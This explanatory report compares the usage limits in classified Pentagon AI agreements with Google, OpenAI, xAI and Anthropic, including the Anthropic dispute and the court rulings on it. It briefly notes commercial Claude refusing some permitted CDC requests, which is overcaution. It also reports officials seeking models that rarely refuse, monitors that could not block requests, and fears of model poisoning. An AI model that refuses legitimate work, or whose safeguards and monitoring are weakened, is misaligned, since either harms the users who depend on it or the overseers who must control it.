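# Limits on military AI in the Pentagon's classified agreements: Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic compared

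## Background: how the Pentagon buys AI models and where limits on their use can sit

On 27 April 2026 Google amended its contract with the US Department of Defense, the Pentagon, to let the military use its artificial intelligence (AI) models for classified work. A Google spokesperson confirmed the amendment, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026); the date comes from an unnamed person familiar with the deal. The Pentagon may reportedly use the models for "any lawful government purpose". Reuters' *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports* (2026) attributes that wording to the news site The Information, which cited an unnamed person.

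An any-lawful-use clause lets the government use a model for any purpose the law allows, with no further limits set by the company. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the maker of Grok, already had agreements for classified work. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, had refused to drop its prohibitions on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. In February and March 2026, the government ordered Anthropic's products out of federal and military systems. The courts have since partly struck down and partly upheld that order.

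The law limits what the military can do with these companies' models, and a company can add further limits by writing them into a contract or building them into the model. Most of the contracts are secret or redacted, so outsiders have to piece the terms together from company statements, released documents, court findings and anonymous sources, which are not all equally reliable.

### The July 2025 agreements

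The four companies entered this market on similar terms. On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million. The stated aim was to develop "agentic AI workflows", in which a model uses software tools to carry out a series of steps instead of answering a single question. The Pentagon had already made OpenAI's award in June, according to Washington Technology's *Pentagon awards multiple companies $200M contracts for AI tools* (2025).

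These were prototype "other transaction" agreements, which are exempt from most ordinary federal purchasing rules. The Pentagon initially committed $1,999,998 each to Anthropic and Google, according to the Department of War's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025), an amount far below the ceiling. (The Pentagon has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025.) That notice lists July 2026 as the estimated completion date, but Anthropic described its agreement as lasting two years.

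The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* describes more than 400 pages of paperwork on the four deals, which reporters obtained through a lawsuit under the Freedom of Information Act. Besides selling access to software, all four companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making", in fields from logistics and intelligence to warfighting. They also agreed to advise the Pentagon on its AI strategy, forecast the risks of future models and join tabletop exercises. In return, the Pentagon could brief them on its missions and the threats it faced. Later amendments added deliverables, but the government blacked out their descriptions.

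### GenAI.mil and the classified networks

Most Pentagon staff encounter these models on GenAI.mil, an in-house website for unclassified work. It opened on 9 December 2025 with a government version of Google's Gemini, as the Department of War announced in *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025). The Pentagon certified the site for Impact Level 5, which covers sensitive but unclassified information. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said 80,000 people used it at the launch and 1.5 million a day by June 2026, according to Constantin's *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (2026).

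ChatGPT and Grok joined the site on 31 August 2026. Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that officials had also planned to add Claude, but the dispute with Anthropic ended that plan.

A classified network is a government computer network for secret information, and outsiders, including a supplier's ordinary staff, cannot see what happens on it. Impact Level 6 covers secret data, and Impact Level 7 is a semi-official name for the most highly classified systems, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). Claude was used on classified networks well before the 2026 agreements. The data company Palantir had built it into Maven, a set of military software tools.

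On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced that eight companies would put their technology on both levels for "lawful operational use". The Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists OpenAI, Google, SpaceX (which had absorbed xAI), NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some of the companies were still settling details. Michael told reporters that by September about 90% of the classified work had moved off Anthropic's models, and that Maven's users were working with ChatGPT and Grok (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

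### What a language model does for a military user

Gemini, ChatGPT, Grok and Claude are large language models, which are programs that developers train on very large collections of text to respond fittingly to written requests. A model with access to other software can also carry out tasks, such as searching a database and writing up what it finds.

The simplest military use of an AI model is summarizing documents. An analyst with too little time to read ten thousand field reports can ask for the passages that mention a certain port. Anthropic described Claude's work on classified networks in roughly these terms, as rapidly processing vast amounts of complex data. Models can also help with planning. A staff officer might ask for a draft schedule for moving fuel and spare parts, then correct it. Lopez reports in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* that ChatGPT on GenAI.mil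 supports unclassified documents for planning, policy, logistics and administration.

The disputed uses go further. A model can go through reports on an enemy force and propose targets in order of priority, for an officer to accept or reject. According to The Intercept, the Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026 that US Central Command had used Anthropic's models in the bombing of Iran, including for "target identification".

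Ranking a list of warehouses by importance is much the same task for a model whether the list is used for resupply or for bombing. The two uses differ in the data the user provides and in what people or other machines do with the answer. The companies and the Pentagon have therefore argued mostly about how models may be used, and much less about which model to sell.

### Four places where a limit can sit

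**The law** binds the Pentagon whatever a supplier has agreed to. Congress can change statutes and the president can change executive orders, but some rules are the Pentagon's own. The requirement that commanders keep "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" comes from a Pentagon directive, which the department can rewrite. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) noted in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that no statute forbids autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated. Courts and congressional committees can check whether the Pentagon obeys the law, but only if they learn what it is doing. Warren complained that Congress had received no meaningful details of how the military planned to use these tools.

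A company can use **the contract** to prohibit uses that the law would allow. Neither side can change such a term alone. The Pentagon knows how its own staff use a model, but the supplier sees only what the arrangement allows. If the supplier does discover a breach, the usual remedy is to terminate the contract. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) says the company could terminate the agreement if the government violated its terms.

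**The usage policy** is the set of rules a company writes for its customers, and the company can rewrite it at will. OpenAI banned "military and warfare" uses until about two years ago, and Google reversed a similar ban a year later, as The Intercept points out. But a policy binds a customer like the Pentagon only if that customer has accepted it. The fullest evidence is the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from Anthropic's lawsuit against the government. Anthropic had a separate policy for Pentagon work, looser than its commercial one. It permitted foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited the two uses at issue. The court found that this policy was "a purely contractual limit" and that Anthropic could not enforce it by technical means or directly see what the Pentagon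 did with Claude. For a military customer, the usage policy is therefore in effect part of the contract, and an any-lawful-use clause displaces it. Hegseth ordered such clauses into the Pentagon's AI contracts in a January 2026 strategy memorandum.

**Safeguards** are technical measures: training a model to refuse certain requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, and monitoring its use. They can block a request without anyone having to notice a breach first. The consumer version of ChatGPT refuses to rank targets for a drone strike, according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026). Safeguards can also block work that nobody meant to forbid. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, until Anthropic and its partners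 fixed the problem.

The company that trains a model decides what it will refuse, but control after delivery depends on who runs it. The version of Claude for national security customers had a monitor that scored the risk of each request, but the monitor could not block anything and Anthropic could not read the scores. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic could not alter a model or shut it down once it was in place. OpenAI says that for its own classified work, it runs the models in the cloud and keeps control of the filters. A user sees a refusal at once, but the supplier needs access to the monitoring records to see refusals or the requests that got through.

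### Timeline

Judge Rita Lin (2026) heard Anthropic's case in San Francisco, and her August order is the source for this report's account of the dispute up to early March 2026.

- **June 2025:** The Pentagon awards OpenAI a prototype contract.
- **14 July 2025:** The Pentagon announces the agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.
- **Autumn 2025:** The Pentagon tells Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude, during talks about adding it to GenAI.mil.
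- **9 December 2025:** GenAI.mil opens with Gemini.
- **9 January 2026:** Hegseth issues the AI strategy memorandum.
- **23 February 2026:** The news site Axios reports xAI's agreement for classified systems, which Warren cites.
- **24 February 2026:** Hegseth gives Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree.
- **27 February 2026:** President Trump orders all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and OpenAI signs its agreement for classified networks.
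- **2 March 2026:** OpenAI publishes additional contract language on surveillance.
- **3 March 2026:** Hegseth formally designates Anthropic a supply chain risk, a finding that its products endanger national security, which bars them from covered purchases.
- **26 March 2026:** Lin issues a preliminary order restoring the position before the government's measures against Anthropic.
- **8 April 2026:** A federal court denies Anthropic's motion to lift the "supply chain risk" label, according to a New York Times report that Warren cites.
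- **27 April 2026:** Google signs its amendment for classified work.
- **1 May 2026:** The Pentagon announces agreements with eight companies for classified networks.
- **27 August 2026:** Lin strikes down one of two supply chain risk designations.
- **31 August 2026:** ChatGPT and Grok join GenAI.mil.
- **25 September 2026:** The federal appeals court in Washington upholds the other designation by two votes to one, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

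### Which contract texts are public

Heavily redacted paperwork from all four July 2025 agreements is public. Much less is public about the contracts for classified networks. When The Intercept described the files in September 2026, the government had released only one of these contracts, OpenAI's, and had blacked out its entire "System Oversight" section. OpenAI has also published what it says is the wording of several clauses, but it chose which ones to show.

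The classified agreements of Google and xAI have not been released. Outsiders know about Google's terms, including some stated limits and the lack of any veto, only from an anonymous source, as reported in Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal*. Anthropic never signed an equivalent agreement, and its position appears in its own statements and in emails that the court quoted. On 6 July 2026, Warren asked Hegseth for the full terms of all eight agreements announced in May and asked whether they were identical.

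Even a released document may not be the text in force. One OpenAI file calls for models with "minimal refusal rates". A government lawyer confirmed to The Intercept that it was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation. OpenAI and the Pentagon now call it a draft. The government has redacted everything under the corresponding heading in the version OpenAI signed on 27 February.

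## The Pentagon's case for any lawful use, and xAI's acceptance of it

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set the policy on 9 January 2026 in *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, a six-page memorandum to senior leaders and commanders (Department of War, 2026). Most of it is about speed. Hegseth wanted an "AI-first" force, with the latest commercial models available to troops within 30 days of public release. He started seven projects to set the pace, including Agent Network, which is to develop AI agents for managing battles "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it). He also told staff that moving too slowly was a greater risk than "imperfect alignment", meaning models that do not behave quite as people intend.

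The order on contracts comes near the end, in a section on "Responsible AI" subtitled "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". In it, Hegseth objected to ideological "tuning" that makes a model's answers less truthful and, separately, to suppliers' rules. He wrote that the Pentagon must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment 180 days, until 8 July 2026, to put standard "any lawful use" language into any contract for AI services. He did not supply the wording, define "lawful" or name anyone to settle doubtful cases.

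Three days later Hegseth spoke at SpaceX's launch site in Texas. According to the Department of War's *Remarks by Secretary of War Pete Hegseth at SpaceX*, he redefined responsible AI as truthful AI "employed securely and within the laws governing the activities of the department". He added, "We will not employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars." Under this definition, any secure and lawful use of a truthful model is responsible, whereas Anthropic wanted its contract to prohibit some lawful uses.

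### The argument against a supplier's veto

Most of the public argument came from Under Secretary Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic. It concerns who is accountable for the use of force. Congress, which writes the law, and the president, who commands the military, answer to voters, but a software company's executives do not. Michael told CBS News (*Pentagon official on Anthropic AI feud*) that the military's rules could not be "in the hands of one private company". He said the Pentagon wanted to treat AI "like any other technology", and that if the department broke the law, "that's on us". Fortune (2026) quoted him saying more bluntly that a company could not sell AI to the department and then stop it from doing "Department of War things".

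Supporters outside the Pentagon made the same case. Joel Thayer is a lawyer at the America First Policy Institute, which filed the only outside brief on the government's side in the Washington appeals court. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepted that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but argued that it could not expect to become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". Fox News (2026) reported that Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche wrote that operational control belonged to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company".

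This is a good argument for letting the Pentagon choose its suppliers, and few people dispute its right to do so. The US District Court for the Northern District of California agreed that the department could pick whichever vendor it liked, though it ruled against the government. But "veto" is a strong word for Anthropic's two prohibitions, because they ruled out kinds of use in advance and gave the company no say over particular missions. The Pentagon had also tolerated them for some time. After 18 months of vetting, its security agency gave Anthropic a top secret facility clearance while the restrictions were in force.

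Michael's more practical complaint was that nobody can list in advance what the military will need. SecurityWeek's *Pentagon's Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic* summarizes his account of months of talks with the company, which he gave on the *All-In* podcast in March 2026. In one hypothetical case he put to Anthropic, the United States had 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile, too little time for a human operator to pick out the target by eye. He argued that an automated response would carry little risk because it would take place in space against an incoming weapon. Another case involved a drone swarm. He said Anthropic offered an exception each time, and he concluded that exceptions would not work because he could not predict every use of AI over the next 20 years.

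With a list of exceptions, the military would have to go back to its supplier whenever a new need arose, perhaps in the middle of a war, and the supplier could refuse. An any-lawful-use clause avoids that. But Michael chose easy cases, such as shooting down a missile or drones approaching a base full of sleeping soldiers, where the targets are machines. These cases count against a ban on all autonomous weapons, but much less against a narrower ban on weapons that select people as targets. Anthropic disputed parts of his account of the talks.

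The appeals court gave most weight to the Pentagon's argument that a model might fail in the middle of an operation. Until February 2026 Claude was the only one of these models on the classified networks, so the Pentagon had no ready substitute. *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) reports that Michael feared what would happen to troops if "some guardrail picked up, some refusal happened" during a raid. Michael also worried that a rogue developer could "poison the model". He wanted several suppliers on identical terms so that he could switch between them. In September the court's majority sided with Hegseth on the risk to operations. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of "the deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly", according to Reuters.

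But a contract clause cannot make a program stop. Refusals come from safeguards, which a supplier can leave unchanged when it signs an any-lawful-use clause, and Anthropic could not switch Claude off remotely. By August the government had conceded to the US District Court for the Northern District of California that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. A contractual limit does carry a longer-term risk, because it gives the supplier a reason to end the agreement or withhold the next version, which would hurt a military with only one supplier. Hiring a second supplier reduces this risk whatever the contracts permit.

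The Pentagon also says it does not want to do what Anthropic forbade. Its chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it had "no interest in using AI to conduct mass surveillance of Americans", which he called illegal, and did not want autonomous weapons that "operate without human involvement". CBS News reported that the Pentagon believes the contract need not address either use because law and internal policy already do. Michael offered to acknowledge those laws and policies in writing and invited Anthropic to join the military's AI ethics board, but he would not sign a prohibition. He said that adversaries such as China were also using AI and that the Pentagon would never promise a company in writing not to defend itself. Anthropic replied that the offer came with "legalese that would allow those safeguards to be disregarded at will".

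If the Pentagon wanted neither of the uses Anthropic prohibited, a ban would hardly restrict it. Michael's remarks suggest why it resisted. On the podcast he said he needed a partner who would work with him on autonomous systems, "because someday it'll be real". He also complained that Anthropic "didn't want us to bulk-collect public information on people" with its model. Such collection may well be legal, and the Pentagon may not regard it as mass surveillance. Parnell's assurances therefore seem to cover less than Anthropic's two prohibitions did.

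### The Venezuela episode

Pentagon officials most often cite an incident that followed the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026. The US military used Claude during the operation, according to two unnamed sources in Axios' *Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud* (2026). The military accessed the model through Palantir's software. In *Palantir partnership is at heart of Anthropic, Pentagon rift*, Albergotti (2026) writes that Claude was on the screens of officials monitoring the raid.

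The Pentagon's version comes mainly from an unnamed senior official who spoke to Albergotti. At one of Palantir and Anthropic's regular check-ins, soon after the raid, someone from Anthropic discussed the operation with a senior Palantir executive. The executive got the impression that Anthropic disapproved, and was alarmed enough to tell the Pentagon. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) gives a simpler account from a senior official, in which an Anthropic executive contacted a Palantir executive to ask whether Claude had been used in the raid. Michael later told the story on the record and called it a "whoa moment" for the Pentagon's leaders, who realized how much they depended on one company.

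Anthropic called the account Albergotti had heard "false". A spokesman said the company had not discussed the operation with industry partners, or expressed concerns to them, "outside of routine discussions on strictly technical matters". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied that the company had voiced any such concern when Hegseth raised the matter with him in February. He added that its red lines had never got in the way of the Pentagon's work, according to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026). Two days later he said publicly that Anthropic had "never raised objections to particular military operations".

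The two versions conflict less than the word "false" suggests, since an Anthropic employee could have asked a routine question that a nervous partner heard as disapproval. Nobody has pointed to a written record of the conversation, and the Pentagon's account of its tone depends on the impression of one unnamed Palantir executive. Neither version has Claude refusing a request or Anthropic trying to interrupt the raid. Albergotti doubts that Claude mattered much to the raid, since language models usually make up only 10% to 20% of a Palantir application.

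Several people briefed on the matter told Albergotti that the exchange caused the rupture between Anthropic and the Pentagon. It cannot have caused the demand for any lawful use, which the Pentagon had made the previous autumn, but it probably made officials less willing to compromise. A supplier that cannot see into a classified network has few ways to learn how the military uses its model, and asking a partner is one of them. If the Pentagon treats such a question as a threat, the supplier can hardly check whether the military is obeying a prohibition.

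### What is known of xAI's agreement

xAI gave the Pentagon what it wanted from Anthropic. On 23 February 2026, the day before Hegseth met Amodei, an unnamed defense official confirmed that the company had signed an agreement for Grok on classified systems, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026). The New York Times had reported the signing first. xAI had accepted the "all lawful use" standard, Axios wrote, and did not respond to requests for comment. In March Michael said on the record that xAI, OpenAI and Google had all agreed to the Pentagon's terms.

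Hardly anything else about the terms is public. The contract's wording, price and length are unknown. More importantly, the public record doesn't show whether xAI or the government runs the model, whether xAI kept any filters, whether it can see records of use, or whether it may terminate the agreement if the Pentagon breaks the law. The reports mention no red lines of xAI's own. The company may have asked for none, or its requests may not have been reported.

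xAI's merger with SpaceX makes the terms even harder to trace. The Pentagon's May list of eight companies includes SpaceX but not xAI. Vincent reported that by August the supplier of Grok on GenAI.mil was "Starshield AI". Starshield is SpaceX's brand for government work. It is unclear whether the February agreement still applies or a new one has replaced it. In July, Senator Warren (2026) asked Hegseth how the two sets of terms differed, and whether the Pentagon had offered any of the eight companies narrower language than it had offered Anthropic.

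Although its terms are unknown, the xAI deal gave the Pentagon more leverage. Officials admitted to Axios that replacing Claude would be very difficult, but the deal gave them a starting point. They also insisted that Google and OpenAI accept the same standard. Warren cited a later New York Times report that officials hoped the May agreements would push Anthropic to drop its reservations.

The best evidence of how the military uses Grok is a sworn statement by the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley. The Justice Department filed it on 15 June with a brief supporting xAI, which the NAACP, a civil rights organization, had sued over air pollution from the gas turbines that power one of its data centers. Stanley said Grok was already in use within Maven, the military's AI-assisted targeting program, according to Space War's *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran*. He said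 Maven had helped US forces hit 2,000 targets in 96 hours during the attack on Iran, and he praised the "greatly increased operational efficiency" that Grok made possible. But his figures cover Maven as a whole, and the military was still using Claude in that war, so they do not show how much Grok contributed. eWeek's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Helped Direct 2,000 US Strikes in Iran* notes that the filing did not describe Grok as making battlefield decisions on its own.

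The Justice Department told the court that Grok's availability was "a matter of paramount national security". Grok was one of only three models suitable for critical work on secret and top secret networks, according to E&E News' *Trump DOJ supports Musk-owned data center in suit by NAACP*. Less than four months after the agreement, the government was describing a dependence on xAI much like the one on Anthropic that had alarmed Michael. An any-lawful-use clause does not remove that dependence. Albergotti's main example of a technology supplier interfering in a war is Elon Musk, who reportedly cut off Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, during a Ukrainian military operation.

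When Hegseth confirmed in January that the Pentagon would adopt Grok, the model was also facing a worldwide backlash because users could make sexualized images of people, including children, without their consent (Bloomberg Government, *Hegseth Slams Risk-Averse Defense Culture in Starbase Visit*, 2026). Hegseth promised Grok on GenAI.mil that same month, but it arrived seven months late. Its Impact Level 5 certification covers the security of the system that hosts the model and gives little indication of whether the model's answers are right. In her July letter, Warren asked what tests the Pentagon runs to compare the accuracy of different suppliers' models, and how it checks targeting information that AI produces. Her questions covered all eight companies, not just xAI.

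### Who decides what is lawful

The main objection to an any-lawful-use clause is that the customer also interprets the law. Pentagon lawyers decide, often in secret, whether a use is legal, and the supplier has given up any other grounds for objecting. Warren argues that the standard "leaves the door wide open to gross violations of domestic civil liberties" and to civilian harm. She points out that the Pentagon regularly buys large commercial datasets that include Americans' personal data.

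Hegseth's memorandum strengthens the objection. He set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" with power to "waive non-statutory requirements", and ordered officials to bring existing AI guidance into line with the new strategy. The rule on human judgment in the use of force is non-statutory. Hegseth did not list the rules that the board might waive, and there is no public sign that it has acted on this one. But the weapons policies that Michael offered to acknowledge in writing are rules that his own department can change.

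He replied to the objection, "At some level, you have to trust your military to do the right thing." One argument for this is that somebody has to interpret any limit, and "mass surveillance" is no clearer than "lawful". If Anthropic decided what its own prohibitions meant, it too would be judging its own case, and it has a business to protect and does not answer to voters. Thayer wants to leave the terms of war to "those most accountable to the American people".

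That is a fair answer to who should have the last word, but a weaker one to Warren's complaint about secrecy, which makes it hard for courts and Congress to check the Pentagon. A prohibition in the contract would at least give one party outside the government grounds to object. Hegseth did not want that, and told Anthropic in February that the Pentagon had many other vendors and that they "would never hold any veto power" over it.

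## Anthropic's refusal: two prohibited uses and the reasons for them

US agencies had been using Claude for about a year when the Pentagon first asked Anthropic to allow any lawful use, in the autumn of 2025. Anthropic had already relaxed many of its ordinary rules for those agencies, and during the talks it gave up most of the rest. It kept two prohibitions, one because it thought its models were not good enough for that use and the other mainly because it thought the law was out of date.

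### What Anthropic already allowed

The Pentagon used Claude through other contractors' software. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found that from March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models Anthropic built for national security customers. Anthropic wrote in its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which opened its lawsuit, that it had designed these models to meet the agencies' requests, including better handling of classified information and a better command of important languages. Claude Gov is also less likely than the civilian version to refuse requests about military operations or threats.

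Anthropic also loosened its written rules for the Pentagon. Its general usage policy forbids customers from designing weapons, exploiting weaknesses in computer systems or watching people without their consent. By January 2026, its separate policy for Pentagon work permitted the intelligence analysis and cyber operations already mentioned and, according to the court, some intelligence collection.

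The two prohibitions applied throughout, but Anthropic has worded them in several ways. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed with the Washington appeals court, states that the policy "broadly prohibited" using Claude in connection with lethal autonomous warfare and domestic mass surveillance. The complaint words the first prohibition more narrowly, as "lethal autonomous warfare without human oversight". Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, objected to "fully autonomous weapons", which he defined as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely" and automate both the choice of target and the attack. Amodei's definition and the complaint would probably allow Claude to run a drone that picks its own targets while an officer watches and can call it off, but the brief's wording might not.

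In an interview on 27 February 2026, Amodei said that Anthropic accepted "98 or 99%" of what the Pentagon wanted to do and that, to the company's knowledge, nobody in the field had run into either limit (*CBS News' Read the full transcript of our interview with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*). The second claim is weak evidence because Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude, but it fits the public record. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) noted in April that the Pentagon was not publicly known to be using Claude, or any similar model, inside an autonomous weapon.

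### Weapons: the models are not reliable enough

In his February statement, Amodei objected to fully autonomous weapons because today's models are "simply not reliable enough" to run them. But he called partly autonomous weapons, like those in use in Ukraine, "vital to the defense of democracy", and wrote that even fully autonomous ones might prove critical.

The complaint gives the technical reasons. A language model draws its answer from a range of likely continuations, so it can respond differently to the same request. It can also present false information as certain. An analyst can check a model's summary against the documents, but an autonomous weapon fires before anyone can check the model's output. On CBS, Amodei gave the examples of a civilian shot by mistake and an attack on friendly troops. Anthropic told the court that it had never trained or tested Claude for this work.

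Anthropic bases this argument on its knowledge of the product. In an email of 15 January 2026, which the court quoted, Amodei told Under Secretary Emil Michael that the proposed limits came from understanding the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and were not an attempt to second-guess the military about its own operations. A manufacturer is well placed to make such a claim, but the military can also test the models itself. The court found that the Pentagon and its cloud providers evaluate every new Claude model before anyone uses it in operations. If those tests showed that a model could reliably distinguish soldiers from civilians, the reliability argument would no longer support a ban.

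Amodei's second concern would remain even if the models improved. A human army has many people who can refuse an unlawful or senseless order. He asked CBS viewers to imagine 10 million drones under the command of one person or a small group, and said the country needed to discuss "who is holding the button and who can say no".

So Anthropic would need both more reliable models and an agreed form of oversight before it dropped this limit. Amodei said the company had offered to work with the Pentagon on reliability by developing prototypes in a "sandbox", a closed test environment, but that officials were not interested unless they could do whatever they wanted from the start. He did not name an error rate or a test that would satisfy him, either in his statement or on CBS. Without one, Anthropic would decide when the weapons ban should end, and the Pentagon could not plan for when that would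 happen.

### Surveillance: the law has not caught up

Anthropic's main worry about surveillance is that the models would do it well. Under current law, Amodei wrote, the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. He told CBS that analyzing purchased data in bulk "actually isn't illegal. It was just never useful before the era of AI." No agency had enough people to read all the records. A team of analysts might spend a week working out from phone locations where one person sleeps, worships and sees a doctor, while a model could write the same profile for everyone in a city.

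If that is right, a promise to obey the law gives no protection, because the law allows what Anthropic wanted to prevent. This is why Anthropic refused an any-lawful-use clause even from officials who said they had no wish to spy on Americans. It also raised a lesser concern about reliability. According to the court, it feared that Claude might end up "collecting more information about U.S. persons than the user intended".

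Amodei said it was "Congress's job" to deal with the government's bulk purchases of personal data, and that the courts' reading of the Fourth Amendment, which protects Americans from unreasonable searches, was also out of date. A statute that restricted the purchase and analysis of such data would prevent much of what Anthropic's prohibition was meant to prevent. It is less clear what Anthropic would do if Congress voted to allow mass surveillance, but on CBS Amodei called it "an abuse of the government's authority, even where it's technically legal", which suggests that he would still oppose it. He said nothing comparable about autonomous weapons, to which he was not "categorically" opposed.

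The limit covers only surveillance inside the United States. Anthropic supports the use of Claude for lawful foreign intelligence, although its argument about scattered data applies equally to people in other countries. Amodei treats foreign surveillance differently because he wants democracies to use AI against autocratic rivals such as China and Russia, but not against their own citizens.

### An unelected company, and a military supplier

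CBS's Jo Ling Kent pressed Amodei on why the head of a private company should decide such things instead of the government, pointing out that Boeing does not tell the military what to do with its aircraft. Amodei replied that a private company may choose what to sell, and that the Pentagon could buy from someone else. He also argued that generals understand aircraft, which have been around for a long time, whereas AI changes so fast that its makers know best what it can do reliably. He agreed that companies should not settle these questions in the long run. He wanted Congress to do it, and saw Anthropic's limits as a stopgap because Congress is slow.

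The first answer is the strongest, because refusing to sell a service is a much smaller power than commanding an army. It was weaker in practice while the Pentagon had no ready substitute for Claude. The comparison with Boeing works against Amodei on surveillance, because his case there rests on a view of civil liberties, on which Anthropic's engineers have no special authority. Kent also asked how Congress could catch up if the technology kept accelerating. Amodei replied that "there's only catching up once", because the issues are few, but he gave no reason to think AI will raise only two issues.

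The legal publication Lawfare, quoted in *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026), complained that a defense secretary and a chief executive were setting the terms for military AI through "bilateral haggling" when Congress should be setting them. Amodei largely agrees, but he and the Pentagon disagree about what a supplier should do until Congress acts.

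Critics of military AI make nearly the opposite complaint, that Anthropic forbids too little. *Human Rights & Tech Justice Organizations Urge Court* (Center for Constitutional Rights, 2026) describes a brief that four organizations filed in Anthropic's lawsuit, supporting neither side. They argued that the limit on fully autonomous warfare overlooks the danger to civilians from semi-autonomous systems, in which a person still approves each attack. An officer who approves a long list of targets from a model, with a few seconds for each, may add little judgment. Anthropic's prohibition would not apply, because a human made the final choice.

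The Intercept found in the released documents that all four companies' July 2025 agreements mention refining models for "autonomous systems". Sophia Goodfriend, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, told the site that this casts doubt on the limits the companies claim to have set. The phrase does not prove that Anthropic broke its own rule, since an autonomous system need not be a weapon and the company had openly offered to do research on autonomous weapons. But it does show that Anthropic was willing to work close to its limit.

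Anthropic did not comment to The Intercept on its contract. Amodei has said generally that he wants the military to use Claude for almost everything, because he believes the United States must be able to defend itself. That explains why he accepts semi-autonomous weapons, but it does not solve the problem of the hurried officer. When Bloomberg asked him whether Claude had played a part in an American airstrike that killed 120 schoolchildren in Iran, he said he did not know.

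### The negotiation, September 2025 to February 2026

The Pentagon raised the demand in the talks about GenAI.mil, which Anthropic dates to September 2025. It soon extended the demand to every present and future use of Claude and sent part of a draft contract. The court found that Anthropic had agreed to drop most of its restrictions, but the court did not say which ones. Hegseth issued his memorandum on AI contracts in January 2026, when the two sides had been arguing for months.

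They met on 4 December 2025 and fell out over the hypothetical missile attack that Michael later described on a podcast. Albergotti, citing unnamed people familiar with the administration, reports that Amodei said the Pentagon should check with Anthropic during the attack. Michael repeated this in a sworn declaration, writing that officials would have to call the company "in real time" for an exception. Anthropic called the story "patently false" and told Albergotti that every version of its proposed contract would have allowed missile defense.

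Michael's podcast account does not make clear whether Anthropic meant to write its exceptions down in advance or grant them by telephone. Only exceptions granted by telephone would have given Anthropic a say during a battle. The court found no evidence that the company had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage restrictions.

Amodei and Michael exchanged emails and draft clauses from that day until 4 March 2026. The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026) quotes several of the emails from the court record. In January, after weeks of silence, Michael wrote that he hoped to hear Anthropic's "revised POV". When Amodei restated his two limits, Michael called them "just not workable" and offered "one more chance to align on core principles". He also rejected the idea behind the missile exception, writing that the military saw "no distinction"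 between defensive and offensive weapons. He had a point, since a system that shoots down missiles may also be able to shoot down a crewed aircraft. An exception for defense would therefore need to specify the targets as well as the purpose.

Both men complained about press coverage. On 15 February Amodei wrote that some of Anthropic's intent "may have gotten lost in the back and forth on legal language", according to Internal Tech Emails' *Anthropic and Dario Amodei* (2026). Around the same time, an unnamed Pentagon source told Axios that the department was close to cutting ties with Anthropic and would "make sure they pay a price for forcing our hand", according to the complaint.

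### The wording Anthropic rejected

Pentagon officials told CBS that they had agreed in principle to both restrictions. Amodei disputed this, saying the Pentagon had sent language that seemed to meet Anthropic's terms but contained qualifications such as "if the Pentagon deems it appropriate" and "to do anything in line with laws". He quoted only these fragments on CBS, and they may not be the draft's exact words.

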